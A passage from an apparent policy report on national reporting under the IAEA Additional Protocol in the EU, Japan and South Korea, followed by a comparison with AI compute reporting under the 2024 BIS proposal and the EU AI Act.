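For most respondents, then, it is more plausible that Euratom saves work than that it duplicates it. The burden of double reporting at mixed companies is hard to estimate without published figures for the hours it takes, but much of it looks avoidable. A national authority could use the site description to start its own form and ask the company only for what is missing, such as the scale of its tube production. This would require no change to the protocol, and the authority should already know about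 the site description from the company's notice.

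## Japan: trial runs, one reactor law and a specialised data centre

In Japan, unlike the European Union, almost every report goes to one regulator under one law. The government had that law ready early, and Japan's protocol entered into force on 16 December 1999, more than four years before Euratom's and nine years before the American one. No state with working power reactors had brought one into force sooner.

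Japan could move quickly partly because it had to amend only one act, while Euratom had to wait for 13 governments. ATOMICA's *保障措置の強化・効率化方策* (2006), an entry on stronger safeguards in a Japanese online encyclopedia of nuclear energy, gives the dates. Officials opened formal talks with the IAEA in March 1998, agreed the text after four rounds and signed it in December. The Cabinet approved the protocol and a bill to amend the reactor law in February 1999, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, had passed both by 7 July.

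Japan also had more to gain than most states from the IAEA's trust. At Rokkasho, a company was building a plant to reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. Japan had already learned that foreign doubts could hold up such a plant. According to JAEA's *我が国の取組み*, a handbook chapter on Japan's safeguards, the United States required a role in developing safeguards technology at Tokai in 1977 as a condition of reprocessing 99 tonnes of fuel there.

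The Japan Atomic Energy Commission later wrote that work against proliferation was vital to the smooth peaceful use of nuclear energy, and that Japan should act on its own initiative instead of waiting for requests. This general policy does not explain why Japan chose 1999, but it fits what the government did. During the negotiations Japan had wanted the nuclear powers to carry the same burdens as its own industry, but it did not wait for them.

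### Practice declarations and visits

Japan proposed that the IAEA test the protocol before it became binding. The trials ran from March 1998 to December 1999, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), the main official account of the system.

The trial runs began at the Tokai research centre of the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute. In August 1998 Japan gave the IAEA a practice declaration covering the buildings on the site and state-backed research that involved no nuclear material. Inspectors then made five practice visits, which included managed access, between November 1998 and July 1999. Japan and the IAEA followed the same procedure at the Oarai Engineering Center, which belonged to another state-backed research body.

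According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, the trials helped both sides agree on what the protocol required, develop procedures for visits and work out what information managed access should cover. The IAEA published the results in 2000, partly to help other states prepare.

The trials probably had little effect on the law itself. The bill was based on a report that an expert group finished in September 1998, before the first practice visit, and the Cabinet approved the bill while the visits were still going on. Officials had more time to use the lessons in the detailed orders, which they completed in December 1999.

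The choice of places also limited what anyone could learn, because both were large nuclear research centres whose staff were used to inspectors. A factory that made reactor parts, or a chemistry department with no nuclear material, would have been a harder test, and the practice declaration did not include manufacturing or private research. The published accounts of the trials do not identify any building or project that was hard to describe. The difficulties that officials described came with the real declaration.

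Japan sent that declaration in the middle of June 2000, about 180 days after the protocol entered into force. It described 4,885 buildings on 151 sites. In *Implementation of the Additional Protocol in Japan*, Ogawa, an official of the government's safeguards office, reported many translation errors. Operators had supplied their information in Japanese, and the government had to translate all of it into English by the deadline. The problem came from the number of buildings, so a trial at two research centres was unlikely to reveal it.

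The IAEA then asked about things it had found in published sources, and Ogawa admitted that the Japanese government sometimes did not know about them. This problem was more serious than a bad translation. The operators had presumably answered the questions they received, but nobody in the government had checked their answers against published sources.

### What the reactor law requires

The duty to report is in the Reactor Regulation Act of 1957, which also governs the licensing and safety of nuclear plants. The government amended the Act in 1999, adding powers only where existing ones were inadequate. Licensed operators already had to account for their nuclear material, so the new powers applied to people the Act had never covered.

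For manufacturers, the Act created the legal category of "internationally-specified activities", which it defines as the activities in Annex I of the protocol. Because the definition refers to the annex, Japan does not have to rewrite the Act when the IAEA's Board changes it. The Cabinet can issue transitional rules for the new activities.

Article 61-9-4 requires any person or company that starts such an activity to notify the regulator within 30 days. The notice gives their name and address, the type and scale of the activity, where it takes place and how long it should last. They must also report any change within 30 days and tell the regulator when the activity stops. If a company goes bankrupt, the trustee must notify the regulator. The article does not apply to an activity that uses nuclear material or other items already under international control, because the user needs a permit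 or must notify the regulator anyway.

A machine shop that begins making reactor control rods on 1 April 2027 would have to give notice by 1 May in Japan, but would have until 31 January 2028 in the United States. The Japanese regulator can therefore spend the rest of the year asking questions, while American officials receive most reports just as they have to start compiling the declaration.

The maximum penalty for failing to notify, or for a false notice, is a fine of 1 million yen, which the court can impose on both the company and the employee responsible. This is about $8,300 at the regulator's summary rate of 120 yen to the dollar, or roughly a fifth of the current American civil maximum. The Japanese fine is criminal, so a company may worry more about the conviction than about the money.

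The education and economy ministries tell the regulator about fuel cycle research that does not involve nuclear material. The regulator can then use Article 67(5) of the Act to demand a report from users of nuclear material "or other persons" if it needs the information for the IAEA. Ignoring the demand, or answering it falsely, carries the same fine of up to 1 million yen. The Act has no equivalent of the American forms AP-3 and AP-4, which a university must submit every year without being asked.

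This is convenient for the chemistry group that tests a reprocessing solvent on rare-earth metals. If the education ministry pays for the work, it can pass on the details from its own files, and the professor may never have to decide whether the project is basic science. If a company pays, the government has the power to get an answer under Article 67(5), but the article does not specify who should be asked.

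### When inspectors arrive

The amended Act also gives Japanese officials and IAEA inspectors the right to enter places with no nuclear material. Under Article 68(8), inspectors may enter any location the IAEA names, within the limits of the protocol, if an official from the regulator is present. In some cases a Foreign Ministry official must also attend. The inspectors may look at records and take the smallest samples they need for tests.

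The article does not let inspectors question people at these visits, although the paragraph on ordinary inspections does. Japanese officials can enter under a separate paragraph, ask questions and carry out the same checks as the IAEA. ATOMICA explains that Japan wanted to be able to do its own checks in case it later disagreed with the IAEA about the findings. A government with its own samples would be in a much better position to argue.

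In Japan, unlike in the United States, an owner who refuses to let the inspectors in commits an offence, again punishable by a fine of up to 1 million yen. But the fine does not get the inspectors in. If the owner of a factory outside a site still refused, Japan would have to try to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

IAEA inspectors made their first visit under the protocol in November 2000 and had made 455 by the end of 2018. About nine in ten checked that a site or other place had no undeclared material or activities. Visits to settle a question about the declaration were rarer but needed more preparation, because the people there often knew little about safeguards. The Nuclear Regulation Authority therefore recommends warning anyone who has had to answer an IAEA question that inspectors may visit. The control-rod maker would be wise to prepare for a visit if it receives a letter asking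 it to clarify its output.

### From a company to Vienna

The machine shop's notice goes first to the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which took charge of safeguards in April 2013 after the Fukushima accident led Japan to reorganise its nuclear oversight. The regulator's safeguards office sends most of the information for the declaration to the Nuclear Material Control Center, a private non-profit foundation in Tokyo. The centre checks that each entry is in the right form, compares the descriptions with the site plans and translates the text into English. It then returns the declaration to the regulator, which submits it to the IAEA through the Foreign Ministry.

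Some information takes a different route. The economy ministry gives its export records to the Foreign Ministry. The Cabinet Office also contributes information, and officials fill some remaining gaps from published sources.

Japan set up the centre in 1972, before it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and has used it to process nuclear accounts since 1977. The 1999 amendment that put the protocol into Japanese law also allowed the centre to carry out routine inspections for the government. In the 2018 financial year it had about 160 staff and a budget of 3.1 billion yen, or about $26 million, most of it from the state. The budget also pays for inspections and laboratories, so it is hardly comparable with the American government's estimate of what it spends on collecting reports, which is about 1/24 as large.

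The centre's most useful contribution to the protocol is probably its experience. Most respondents write a building description once and update it afterwards, while the centre's staff see descriptions from the whole country every year. They base their guidance for operators on past problems, and may notice when two neighbours have described the same storehouse differently. This would be harder for a small ministry team whose members changed jobs every few years.

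The centre also helps the regulator with the weakness that the first declaration exposed. The regulator sends the IAEA translated abstracts of Japanese news reports every week and of scientific articles every month, and supplies full translations on request. The protocol does not require this, but it should also help the government, because officials who read the material before the IAEA does may spot a project missing from the declaration. Judging by its filings, the American government makes no such regular search.

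### Keeping an outside body quiet

Companies might reasonably hesitate to let a private foundation read their reports, especially one that also works for their industry. In a brochure from about 2008, the Nuclear Material Control Center said it did research at the request of Japanese electricity companies as well as the government. The Act allows the centre to do other work only if that work is unlikely to interfere with the proper handling of information. The regulator also approves the centre's operating rules, budget and yearly plan, can inspect its books, and can take away its role.

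Article 61-18 forbids the centre's staff to reveal secrets they learn from processing information, even after they leave. The maximum penalty is a year in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen. This is a stronger threat to an individual employee than the fine for failing to report is to a company.

If a court reads the law literally, the secrecy rule may not cover a company such as the control-rod maker, which has no controlled material and reports only because of the Additional Protocol. In Japanese Law Translation's English version of the reactor law, the *Act on the Regulation of Nuclear Source Material, Nuclear Fuel Material* (1957), the centre's information work concerns the use of "international controlled material". The definition of that term expressly excludes items that only the protocol covers.

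The centre's inspection staff have a similar duty of secrecy, and a Cabinet order can add further tasks under the protocol to their work. An order or a contract may well close the gap. But since the centre handles most of the declaration, it would be simpler if Article 61-10, which defines the centre's information work, named the protocol.

### How many holders report

For 2019 the regulator published detailed figures on nuclear material:

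| Type of holder | Number | Person-days of national inspection | Accounting reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel fabrication | 6 | 226 | 73 |
| Research reactors | 22 | 131 | 58 |
| Power reactors | 57 | 134 | 160 |
| Power reactors at the development stage | 2 | 29 | 6 |
| Reprocessing | 3 | 761 | 42 |
| Other users, such as laboratories | 205 | 357 | 759 |
| Small users, nuclear purposes | 10 | none | 34 |
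| Small users, non-nuclear purposes | 1,786 | not applicable | 3,504 |
| **Total** | **2,091** | **1,638** | **4,636** |

Most of those who report are not in the nuclear industry. The 1,786 small users each hold no more than 300 grams of natural or depleted uranium or 900 grams of thorium, often to stain samples for electron microscopy. They are exempt from IAEA safeguards, but they need a Japanese licence and normally report twice a year. Japan voluntarily tells the IAEA how much each location has.

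The small users sent 68 fewer reports than if each had sent two. Some reports may have been late, but the shortfall was also 68 in 2018, so it is more likely that a fixed group of licensees did not have to send the usual two.

These figures show very little about reporting under the protocol because they count only accounts of nuclear material. The regulator's yearly table has no column for manufacturers' notices or research projects, so it shows how many times laboratories reported their uranium but not how many companies make control rods or zirconium tubes. American filings contain errors, but they include those totals. Japan could add the number of manufacturers' notices and the number of research projects to its table without naming anyone.

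The table is not much help with unregistered material either. Small users are the most likely to have it, since a bottle of uranium stain can easily stay in a university or school cupboard after the person who bought it has left. Using such material without the required permit can bring a fine of up to 3 million yen. The regulator issued 27 new licences to small users in 2018 and 43 in 2019, but did not say whether any of these users had just discovered old stock. Anyone who finds old stock would presumably have to apply for a licence or hand it to a licensed holder. If the regulator published the number of such finds each year, outsiders could see whether its register was becoming more complete.

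### What Japan received in return

In June 2004, four years after Japan's first declaration, the IAEA reported its first "broader conclusion" for the country. It had found no sign during 2003 that anyone had diverted nuclear material or was hiding any, and so concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material was in peaceful use. As of March 2021, the IAEA had repeated the conclusion every year.

This was valuable in itself for a country with so much plutonium. Japan had about 187 tonnes at the end of 2019, most of it still inside used reactor fuel. Ordinary accounts could not show that Japan had no secret plant to extract more.

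The conclusion also allowed the IAEA to inspect less often. Used fuel is of little use for a bomb until someone separates the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, so the IAEA could check the fuel less often once it was more confident that no hidden plant existed. ATOMICA's *包括的保障措置協定の追加議定書* (2006), an entry on the protocol, reports that the target for detecting a diversion of such material went from three months to twelve. The IAEA calls this combination of the old inspections and the new information "integrated safeguards". Integrated safeguards began at ordinary power reactors, research reactors and fuel stores in September 2004, and covered every facility in Japan by January 2011.

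At light-water reactors, the most common type, inspections fell from an average of at least four a year to 2.4, according to JAEA. Japan had 53 power reactors in operation in about 2008, so this would have meant at least 85 fewer inspections a year in total. That is far more than the 24 visits the IAEA made under the protocol in 2019 to places of all kinds, so on a simple count, reactor owners had fewer visits overall.

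However, JAEA also writes that the burden on operators has not fallen as much as they had hoped, probably because the IAEA replaced some scheduled inspections with random ones at short notice. Instead of preparing records and bringing in the right staff for a known date, operators have to keep their records in order all year and always have someone available to let inspectors in. They also have to provide the annual building descriptions.

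The Japanese government's own inspections, which normally take place together with the IAEA's, also declined. *最近の我が国における保障措置の実施状況* (2003), a report by the education and science ministry (MEXT), gives 2,311 person-days of inspection for 2002. The total for 2019 was 29 percent lower, but much of that fall may have nothing to do with the protocol, because many reactors stood idle after the Fukushima accident. Reprocessing plants, which need close attention whatever the IAEA concludes about the rest of the country, accounted for nearly half of the 2019 total.

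The bargain looks good for the IAEA and reasonably good for owners of ordinary reactors and fuel plants, but it offers almost nothing to the control-rod maker or to a chemistry laboratory without uranium. Neither had routine inspections before 1999, so neither could have fewer afterwards, yet both now have to send notices and may have to admit inspectors. Their reports help the IAEA conclude that nothing is hidden, which leads to lighter inspections for the electricity companies.

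That is not necessarily unfair, since a one-page notice is little work for a machine shop and its customers are in the nuclear industry. But it means the promise of fewer inspections gives only the reactor owner a reason to cooperate. To get the machine shop to report, the government has to rely on clear guidance, the threat of a fine and its own search for companies that have not come forward.

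## South Korea: laboratory experiments that surfaced with the first declaration

South Korea's undeclared experiments took place at the country's main nuclear laboratory, the state-owned Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), whose research reactor in Seoul was already under IAEA safeguards. The government knew KAERI well, unlike the small, unfamiliar firms that American and Japanese officials have most trouble finding. KAERI scientists had separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium in 2000. South Korea admitted both in 2004, the year its protocol entered into force.

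The fullest public account is the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea*, which Director General Mohamed ElBaradei sent to the Board of Governors in November 2004.

### What the scientists did

From 1979 to 1981, KAERI tested whether a chemical method could enrich uranium to 3 percent uranium-235, enough for power-reactor fuel. The scientists used 700 grams of uranium oxide powder and a column of ion-exchange material. They reached 0.72 percent, barely above the natural level of 0.71, and KAERI then abandoned the effort.

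The plutonium work began in July 1981, when KAERI put a miniature fuel assembly containing 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium into the Seoul reactor. After 82 days of irradiation, the assembly held about 0.7 grams of plutonium. In April and May 1982, scientists dissolved it in a hot cell and treated part of the solution with PUREX, the standard reprocessing method. South Korea believes the resulting solution held under 40 milligrams of plutonium, less than 1/200,000 of the amount the IAEA estimates is needed for a bomb.

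Also in the 1980s, two laboratories made about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal. South Korea told inspectors that it had dismantled both laboratories in 1994, so the IAEA could check the remaining 133 kilograms but not the total the laboratories had made.

KAERI later used a little of this metal to test laser enrichment, which involves vaporising uranium and tuning lasers so that only the uranium-235 atoms lose an electron. A charged plate can then collect those atoms. KAERI was developing the lasers for other metals, such as gadolinium, but between 1993 and 2000 about 14 of its scientists ran at least ten related experiments with uranium. They enriched uranium on three occasions in early 2000. From 3.5 kilograms of metal they obtained 200 milligrams of product, enriched to 10.2 percent on average and 77 percent at most.

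The Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, a news article on ElBaradei's findings, describes 77 percent enrichment as theoretically sufficient for a weapon. But the whole product, enriched to an average of 10.2 percent, contained only about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, so no more than about 26 milligrams of uranium can have reached 77 percent.

South Korea should have told the IAEA about these experiments long before 2004. Its 1975 safeguards agreement required it to account for the uranium and plutonium and to describe the facilities where scientists handled them. The rules that predated the Additional Protocol covered these experiments, but not Iraq's centrifuge workshops.

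In the plutonium case, South Korea also gave the IAEA false information. Its inventory of 31 May 1982 listed the fuel assembly as still in the reactor, although scientists had already dissolved it. In 1983 it wrote the assembly off as unirradiated fuel, which contradicted what it had earlier told the IAEA about the irradiation.

### How each experiment came to light

| Work | Date | What led South Korea to disclose it |
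|---|---|---|
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | IAEA samples and questions; admitted on 31 March 2004 |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | KAERI told the government in June 2004; included with the first declaration on 23 August |
| Uranium metal production | 1980s | Partly the first declaration, partly the inspections that followed |
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–81 | An IAEA question based on published sources; disclosed on 21 October 2004 |

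The domestic collection of reports seems to have played no part in the plutonium disclosure. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the Seoul hot cells. It was cautious about the result because the technique was new. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea admitted nothing. A second set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003. The IAEA asked for an explanation that December, before the protocol was in force, and received one the following March. According to *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004), KAERI had allowed the sampling although the older agreement did not require it to.

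The laser experiments are the best evidence that collecting reports can reveal something new, although the IAEA was already interested in them too. In December 2002 and April 2003 it asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in Daejeon, and South Korea refused both times. The protocol took effect on 19 February 2004, and inspectors visited the centre in March. South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration, and it still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

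KAERI therefore knew roughly when inspectors would be able to wipe the walls of its laser laboratory. In June it had to send the government its share of the declaration, and that month it told the science ministry about the enrichment. Kang and colleagues write that KAERI had worried that it could not keep the secret with the protocol in force. They published this within days of the news and name no source, but the claim fits the dates well.

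The questions KAERI had to answer would probably not have been enough to expose the experiments. *Implementation of the Expanded Declaration and the Complementary Access*, by So, Lee and colleagues at KAERI, reports that KAERI sent 26 entries on research and 77 on buildings. The research entries covered only work without nuclear material. The laser enrichment had used uranium and had ended four years earlier, and KAERI had since taken the equipment apart. A scientist could therefore have answered the questions about current research and buildings truthfully without mentioning it.

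KAERI probably disclosed the enrichment because the report was due and it expected inspectors to take environmental samples. Sampling did expose the plutonium, but South Korea had not yet let inspectors take any samples at the laser centre, so only the prospect of sampling can have mattered there. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *Hayes Says ROK Cover-Up Demonstrated Importance of Inspections* (2004), overstates this by crediting sampling itself with forcing the enrichment into the open.

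Even with KAERI's admission, the first declaration was incomplete. It left out some of the work on uranium metal, which the IAEA learned about only when it sent inspectors. The chemical enrichment emerged two months later, after the agency asked about something it had found in published sources. Japan's government had also been surprised by information in published sources. In both countries, searching old scientific papers before the deadline would have been an easy precaution.

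Some of the omissions may have been honest mistakes. According to So and colleagues, KAERI's staff were unsure what counted as basic research and whether to list a large project as one entry or many. They also struggled to define the boundary of the Daejeon site, where four institutes and many start-ups shared one fence. When inspectors asked about the old experiments, some documents no longer existed, and staff who did not understand safeguards terms gave misleading descriptions of past work. KAERI had an obvious interest in blaming confusion, but people answering such questions for the first time could be expected to have these difficulties.

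Other respondents may not be as forthcoming as KAERI. KAERI had handled uranium, which leaves traces, at a site that inspectors were certain to visit. A company that tests a separation process on rare-earth metals leaves no such traces and may never see an inspector, so it has much less reason to volunteer anything. The case also does not show how many laboratories elsewhere filled in their forms but left out such experiments, because those laboratories are unknown. And since the IAEA had been asking about the laser centre since 2002, nobody can say whether KAERI would have disclosed the experiments in response to the ministry's form alone. A disclosure by a laboratory in which the IAEA had shown no interest would be stronger evidence for the value of domestic reporting.

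### Did the government know?

South Korea's delegate, Cho Chang-beom, told the IAEA's General Conference on 21 September 2004 that the scientists had worked without the government's knowledge and purely for research. He also said that the experiments involved "only about a milligram of nuclear material" and that the government had notified the agency on its own initiative as soon as it found out (IAEA, 2004).

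The first of these claims is hard to test, but the other two were misleading. A month earlier, the government had told the IAEA that the enriched uranium alone came to 200 milligrams, made from 3.5 kilograms of metal. The laser work was the only activity it had disclosed more or less on its own initiative. It admitted the plutonium separation more than four years after the IAEA first raised the matter.

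South Korea said that only KAERI's president had authorised the laser experiments. Chang In Soon, KAERI's director in 2004, said the scientists had wanted "to satisfy their curiosity" (Brooke 2004, *History Of South Korea's Atom Bomb Program Discussed*). A diplomat close to the IAEA told the Arms Control Association that more senior officials had probably known, citing the involvement of 14 government scientists, the expensive equipment and the earlier attempts to deceive the agency.

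This suspicion is reasonable but unproven. KAERI had the lasers for its work on other metals, so the ministry could have paid for them without knowing about the uranium. The 154 kilograms of uranium metal are harder to explain as the work of scientists acting on their own.

South Korea had run a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s until the United States pressed it to stop. David Albright, an American weapons analyst quoted in Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), concluded from the near bomb-grade uranium that "someone wanted to develop a capability to make nuclear weapons." Kang and colleagues disagreed, saying they saw no plan or high-level support and that production for weapons would have needed much larger equipment.

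Kang and colleagues are more convincing on the laser experiments, because a state that wanted a bomb would hardly have stopped after three runs and 200 milligrams. But the small quantities do not make the work harmless. In *Toward Greater Transparency in Non-Nuclear Policy*, Cheon quotes Mark Gorwitz, who argued that once scientists have mastered the physics, building a larger plant is a matter of engineering.

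Whether or not officials knew about the experiments, the case reflects badly on how South Korea collected information. Officials either knowingly gave the IAEA false assurances or vouched for a laboratory without finding out what it had done. The second is easy to believe, because the Technology Center for Nuclear Control, which was supposed to help the ministry supervise KAERI, was affiliated with KAERI.

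### The Board's response

When the Board discussed the case in November 2004, it called the failure to declare the activities a matter "of serious concern" (chair's conclusion, IAEA 2004). It also noted that the quantities were not significant, that there was no sign the experiments had continued and that South Korea was cooperating. It said the case demonstrated "the utility of the Additional Protocol". That is fair for the laser enrichment and the later inspections, but the IAEA had found the plutonium without the protocol.

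The Board did not refer South Korea to the UN Security Council. The agency has to notify the Council if it finds that a state has not complied with its safeguards agreement, but the chair's conclusion does not use the word "non-compliance". The South Korean government had urged the Board not to refer it, according to Dawn's *Seoul urges UN not to report it to Council* (2004). Wolfsthal (2004), in *Seoul Should Not Fear the United Nations Security Council*, thought this request was short-sighted. He argued that a Council resolution would have confirmed South Korea's new openness and shown North Korea how to settle questions about its own programme.

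The lenient outcome probably made it easier for other governments to admit to old experiments, but some laboratories may also have learned from it that hiding them for two decades carries little penalty.

Some of what South Korea told the IAEA leaked, despite the agency's promise of confidentiality. An American newsletter, the Nelson Report, obtained part of the information, and the ministry went public on 2 September to calm the speculation. Newspapers then printed further details, including the 77 percent figure. Cheon, a researcher at a South Korean institute, blames loose control over the IAEA's employees. But some of the articles he cites quoted diplomats, who may have worked for governments rather than the agency. The leaks give companies some reason to worry about their own information, although far fewer journalists would be interested in a list of zirconium-tube makers than in a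 diplomatic scandal.

### A separate control agency and compulsory training

On 18 September 2004 the government announced four principles for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, which mostly repeated existing policy. It said it had no intention of developing nuclear weapons, and that it would be open about its nuclear work, keep to its non-proliferation agreements, and use the trust this earned to expand civil nuclear power.

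The more useful change came in October, when the ministry replaced KAERI's control centre with a separate National Nuclear Management and Control Agency. The new agency took over support for inspections, export control and the information needed for the protocol. According to Cheon, the ministry separated it from KAERI to remove any doubt about its independence. The separation dealt with the most obvious fault in the old system, but it did not guarantee that the new agency would ask harder questions.

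The agency was also to train nuclear scientists and workers in their safeguards duties. According to Lee's *A Study on the National Nuclear Nonproliferation Control Education*, the legislature gave this training a legal basis in December 2005 by amending the Atomic Energy Act. The amendment required certain licensees and people doing nuclear research to take courses on safeguards and on import and export controls. Training was still compulsory in 2021, when Baek Min of the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control listed it and the duty to report among the provisions of the Nuclear Safety Act.

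South Korea had begun to deal with another weakness before the scandal. Under the older agreement, nobody had closely examined depleted uranium that was exempt from ordinary safeguards, and the laser scientists had used such uranium in their early tests. In spring 2004, *Direction and Meanings of Depleted Uranium Research Project* (박, 민 and colleagues, 2004) described a national survey of this material. As with the forgotten bottles in Japanese university cupboards, officials had to find the uranium before they could ask how people were using it.

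Training should help researchers who do not realise that they must declare a test with even a few grams of uranium. It would do less to prevent false entries like the one from 1983, when South Korea wrote off irradiated fuel as unirradiated. An independent agency had a better chance of catching that error, since it only needed to compare the entry with the one from two years earlier.

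## AI developers and data centres: reporting rules in the United States and the European Union

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which collects the American nuclear reports, proposed to collect reports on artificial intelligence (AI) too. Companies would have had to report their largest training runs for building AI models and the largest groups of computers they acquired. The European Union requires similar reports on AI models, and a separate EU law requires data centres to report their energy use.

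None of this information goes to an international agency, because no treaty requires states to declare computing power. But as with nuclear research, private firms hold most of the information.

### Counting the operations in a training run

An AI model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer feeds it text or other data and repeatedly adjusts those numbers so that its output improves. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations. Each operation is one multiplication or addition of numbers stored in a format that can handle both very large and very small values. FLOPs can mean either the total number of operations in a training run or the number per second, which describes a machine's speed.

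The total is roughly the number of chips times each chip's top speed, times the share of that speed they reach in practice (their utilisation), times the length of the run in seconds. For example, a company might use 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other, so their utilisation might be 40 percent.

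- **Top speed of all the chips:** 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁹ operations a second
- **Speed in practice:** 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁸
- **Length of the run:** 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds
- **Total:** about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The total is three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but less than a third of the 10²⁶ in the BIS proposal. Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers. At 30 percent the total would be 2.3 × 10²⁵, and at 50 percent 3.9 × 10²⁵.

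A second method estimates the computation from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word), so a model with 260 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would also need about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator that had both sets of figures could compare them, much as the IAEA compares a state's accounts of its mines and factories. The second method covers only the first stage of training, so its total is too low for a model that its developer then trained heavily on solving problems.

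### The BIS proposal of 2024

In Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require reports on advanced AI models and large computing clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 for its legal authority. The act lets the president demand information from companies to study whether industry can support national defence.

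BIS explained in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were starting to use AI, so the government needed to know how many companies could build advanced models and whether those models were reliable and secure. The government also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. BIS had already sent a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified, and the proposal would have turned that single survey into a permanent reporting duty. BIS described its plan as an "ongoing assessment" of the industry, though a company might have objected that the Act allows industry studies and not a standing register.

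A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would have triggered a report. So would acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical top speed above 10²⁰ operations a second and networking faster than 300 gigabits a second between its machines. Owners would have had to calculate the cluster's speed "without sparsity", meaning without counting gains from skipping zeros, a technique that lets chipmakers advertise higher figures. Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, had a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, and BIS planned to cover them in a separate survey.

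Anyone with a reportable cluster could carry out a reportable run within a month. A cluster of 100,000 chips like those in the example would just reach the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, and at 40 percent utilisation it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. The smaller company with 10,000 chips would need more than nine months.

The definition of a cluster left some doubt about what to count. Many chips work about twice as fast with less precise numbers, and BIS did not specify the precision, so an owner of 60,000 such chips could have been above or below the reporting threshold, depending on the precision. An owner could also have stayed below the threshold by linking two large groups of machines with a slower connection. The order covered anyone who "possessed" a cluster, while the draft rule covered those "coming into possession", which might have excluded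 companies that already had one.

The rule would have covered any American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, including a company's foreign branches, and any individual located in the United States. It would have applied to an American firm's cluster abroad, which makes it broader than the nuclear rules. A foreign company that owned a cluster in Texas directly, without an American subsidiary, seems to have fallen outside the rule.

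### Quarterly questions and 5,000 hours

A company with something to report would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July or October. The email would also have had to cover the company's plans for the next six months, so BIS would normally have learned of a training run before it started. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The company would have had 14 days to complete a deficient answer and seven days to clarify one.

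The questions would have gone much further than those on the nuclear forms. They had to cover:

- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from attack
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were secured
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful
- anything else about safety, reliability or risks to national security

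The executive order also required companies to report each cluster's location and computing power. The draft rule's list of compulsory topics mentions neither. The list was open-ended, so BIS could still have asked about both, but the omission was odd because the rule was partly about clusters.

BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. With 15 respondents, that would have been about 333 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The total is more than five times the hours BIS counts for all American nuclear reports. BIS did not explain how it reached the estimate, and its nuclear forecasts turned out to be far too high, so the estimate may be unreliable.

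With so few companies, BIS could probably have found the respondents easily. Under the draft, a company that had filed a first report and had nothing new to add had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. However, a company that had never reported did not have to confirm that it had nothing to report, so BIS could not have told whether it was below the thresholds or ignoring them.

The Defense Production Act forbids the government to publish information from these surveys unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. Red-team results and details of security measures are sensitive because a foreign intelligence service could use them to learn which models could help make weapons and how well their owners protected them. It would learn little from an output figure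 for zirconium tubes.

BIS also invited comments, due by 11 October 2024, on the thresholds and the quarterly schedule. A large cluster can finish a reportable run in a month, so an annual report could have reached BIS long after the company had released the model. A company might still reasonably have preferred to report once a year, as most nuclear respondents do.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule, and its draft rule had cited the order as part of its legal authority. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could order a similar survey as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. The nuclear reports have a firmer basis in the 2006 Implementation Act, which a president cannot revoke.

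### Notifying the European Commission of a model

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model (one that can do many tasks) is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The EU then treats it as a model with systemic risk, and its provider has extra duties, such as testing it and reporting serious incidents.

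Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will meet it. The second condition is more important. The company with 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ operations on the 29th day of its run, but it could calculate this as soon as it had booked the chips, and the two-week period would probably start then. This gives the Commission some of the advance notice that BIS sought through the six-month outlook in its proposal.

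The threshold creates a presumption that the provider can try to rebut by arguing in its notice that the model does not present systemic risks. The Commission can accept or reject these arguments. It can also designate a model as presenting systemic risks if the model is below the threshold or nobody has submitted a notice about it, using criteria such as the model's size, test results and number of users. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

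The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so it cannot keep a model's status secret, whereas BIS could have. Article 78 protects the confidentiality of the details, including trade secrets and source code. Providers must also keep technical documentation of the number of operations, time and energy used in training, and the Commission's AI Office can ask for this documentation.

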